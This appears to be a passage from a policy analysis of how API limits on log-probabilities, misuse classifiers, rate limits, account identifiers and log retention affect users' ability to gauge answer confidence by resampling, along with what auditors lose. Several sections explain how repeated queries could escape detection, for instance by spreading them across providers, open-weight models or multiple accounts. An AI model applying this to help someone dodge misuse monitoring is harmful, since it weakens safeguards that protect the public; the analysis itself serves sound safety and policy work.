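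How many answers a user needs depends on the precision they want. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, at the usual 95% level, they need about

K = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

samples. The worst case is p = 0.5, where a margin of ten percentage points takes about 96. The table uses that worst case and 2,000-token answers, and leaves out the cost of input. Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* offers half price on batches, in which users submit many requests together.

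| Answers | Margin of error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 96 | 10 points | $7.68 | $1.92 |
| 384 | 5 points | $30.72 | $7.68 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples, but users who only want to filter answers rarely need that precision. If they accept an answer when at least 15 of 20 samples agree, a question that the model answers the same way 90% of the time will pass 99% of the time, while one that it splits evenly between two answers will pass about 4% of the time. Twenty samples are enough to separate those cases, but not to reveal mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

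Users who can't set the temperature lose little of this signal, since lowering the temperature made agreement less informative. One developer in the OpenAI forum thread claims that the company fixes top_p at 0.98 for some models. If so, the model never picks the least likely tokens, which together account for about 2% of the probability at each step. That would hardly change which answer is most common.

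The API could also refuse to return several answers to one request, as Anthropic's compatibility layer does. A user who wants 20 answers then sends 20 requests instead of one, which takes a short loop in a program.

### Probabilities from other models

Users who want token probabilities can still get them from a different model. Limiting how many alternative tokens an API returns doesn't weaken the confidence signal much. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computed confidence from the probability that three open-weight models gave to "yes" as a verdict on mathematics problems. Using only the top 20 probabilities, the most that commercial APIs usually return, instead of the full list changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were almost always among the most likely tokens.

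One model's probabilities don't reveal another model's confidence. A user could instead check an answer from GPT-6 Astra by its cross-model perplexity, but that requires a second model's probabilities for text it didn't write. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed APIs return log-probabilities only for text the model generates itself. OpenAI's API also returned them for text the user supplied until the company removed that option in 2023.

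API restrictions don't apply to open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw access to the probabilities, and no company can screen the answers with a classifier or log them. It's less certain how much these models help in judging a leading closed model's answers. Gorbett and Jana didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one, and an open-weight model may be unable to tell a leading model's correct but unfamiliar answer from a mistake.

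Restrictions on closed APIs therefore do not protect knowledge that open-weight models already have. They could matter only for questions that closed models answer better, and users can still resample on those questions.

### Restrictions on answers and accounts

Companies have other safeguards that affect confidence signals, mostly by limiting the answers a user can get or by making repeated requests easier to trace.

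| Restriction | Effect on a user-built signal |
|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Block answers, and with them every signal computed from those answers |
| Rate limits | Slow down large numbers of samples but rarely affect 20 |
| End-user identifiers | Help a company link repeated requests to one person |
| Verified access | Keeps some models' answers from people without approval |
| Data retention | Lets a company find repeated requests after the event |

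Misuse classifiers are separate programs that check requests or answers for dangerous content. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes cyber and biology classifiers that run while the model is writing and can pause it for several seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 has classifiers for the same two subjects. If a classifier blocks nine answers in ten, 20 requests produce two answers on average, too few for a useful agreement rate. Getting 20 answers would take about 200 requests and leave about 180 blocked ones in the provider's records. So even a classifier that sometimes misses can make resampling conspicuous, if someone looks at the pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers also stop some legitimate work.

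Rate limits do much less. Companies set them high enough for businesses that send thousands of requests, and Anthropic raised its limits in June 2026. A cap on repeats of the same question would be more direct. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar cap on logit-bias queries for each prompt and found serious drawbacks. The company would have to keep a record of every user's queries, and it would have to pool those records across all users to stop one person from spreading queries over several accounts, which creates privacy risks. A cap on repeated questions would have the same problems and would block customers who use majority votes to catch errors.

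Identifiers address part of the problem when people reach a model through another company's app. OpenAI asks such apps to send a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each person. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able to see blocked requests by identifier since June 2026. Anthropic introduced user profiles on October 20, 2026, which let it restrict one end customer instead of the whole business that serves them. Both measures raise the chance that someone loses access, but neither changes what they can calculate from the answers. Both also depend on the app supplying accurate identifiers and on people not having several accounts.

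Verified access has the strongest effect, because people without access can't sample the model at all. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says has the same capabilities as the public Fable 5.2, only to organisations that pass its verification programmes. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work through its Daybreak Blue tier. The Daybreak Red tier requires separate approval and includes models trained for tasks such as penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Verified access protects answers far better than hiding log-probabilities does, but it may shut out qualified researchers who don't belong to an approved organisation.

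A classifier that checks each request as it arrives won't recognise 20 similar ones spread over a week unless the company keeps a record of them. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable and Mythos models by default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run the monitoring on data kept in the customer's systems. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. These are presumably vetted businesses, so the lack of retention may matter little, but Anthropic can't later search their requests for repeated questions.

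Even with complete records, repeated questions are weak evidence of bad intent, because software developers, evaluators and ordinary people who dislike the first answer also ask again. A company would need to combine repetition with other evidence, such as the subject of the questions and previous blocks on the account.

### Why no company sees the comparison

Someone who asks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same question once each leaves one ordinary request with each company. The user compares the answers on their own computer, so none of the companies can tell whether the answers agree, even if each keeps perfect records and checks them for repeated questions. If one of the models is open-weight and runs locally, no company has a record of that request.

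The companies could share logs, but they are competitors, and pooling queries across several companies would pose a greater privacy risk than pooling them within one. A business that sells access to several companies' models is better placed to pool queries. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, already offered Claude models and added OpenAI's in June 2026. But Anthropic describes its Claude offering on Bedrock as having "zero operator access", so Amazon may be unable to read those requests.

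This blind spot is smaller than it seems, because each company can still judge the question itself, and a classifier can block a hazardous request whether or not the user plans to ask elsewhere. Comparing companies' answers helps the user only when at least two companies answer and their models don't share the same mistake. Companies can't measure from their own logs how much more reliable their answers become when combined with a competitor's, which is a reason to test this in evaluations.

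### What auditors and honest developers lose

Researchers use the same signals to find errors, and removing token probabilities can cost them more than it costs someone planning misuse. Suppose one answer with token probabilities and 20 answers without them gave equally good signals. An auditor with 2,500 questions would pay $200 for one 2,000-token answer to each from Claude Fable 5.2 and $4,000 for 20 answers to each, so the restriction would add $3,800. Someone planning misuse with 30 questions would pay $48 instead of $2.40, an increase of about $46.

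The difference is greater when auditors look for small changes in a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses log-probabilities to check whether a provider has altered the model behind an unchanged name, for example by compressing it, changing its hidden instructions or introducing a backdoor (a concealed behaviour that a particular input triggers). If such a change lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to 78%, the log-probability moves from −0.22 to −0.25. An auditor could detect that in a modest number of calls if the log-probability normally varies little between runs. With only the answers, the auditor would need about 6,500 samples from before the change and another 6,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

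These restrictions have limited some audits. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* tests whether AI agents base their actions on information they shouldn't trust. The researchers could run only a weaker version of the test on closed models, and only on two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because the other endpoints they tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Researchers then collect evidence about errors in old models while people use new ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that researchers who use models to grade other models' work can't apply one grading method to every version if only some return log-probabilities.

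*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* gives the most complete count of the confidence methods that API restrictions rule out. Of the methods its researchers ran on open models that operate a computer screen, 13 couldn't run on the leading closed models. Restrictions on log-probabilities blocked only five of these. The other eight needed a model's internal states or attention patterns, which no leading API returns. Another eight methods still worked, including ones based on repeated answers and stated confidence.

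Resampling is a poor replacement when developers are building agents, because agents take many steps to finish a task. Checking 20 samples at each of 50 steps takes 1,000 calls, and the user has to wait for them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that this is rarely acceptable in interactive use and tests only methods that get the model to express its uncertainty in text. Resampling is still practical for someone who is checking a few important answers and can wait an hour for a batch, but an agent needs a quick result to decide whether to ask its user a question.

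Losing access to log-probabilities matters less for reasoning models, because their final-answer probabilities were already poor confidence signals. Auditors can still use log-probabilities for other purposes, such as detecting changes to the model. Restoring them to everyone would also help people who want to copy models, and published research supports that risk much more strongly than the risk of misuse of confidence signals.

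Giving approved auditors access to log-probabilities would avoid much of this trade-off. Anthropic already lets researchers apply for continued use of retired models through its External Researcher Access Program, and the EU code expects companies to give model evaluators access to logits where appropriate. A company could offer log-probabilities to approved researchers on similar terms, while disabling logit bias and limiting the number of queries. Auditors would then need to buy only one answer instead of the twenty they have to buy now.
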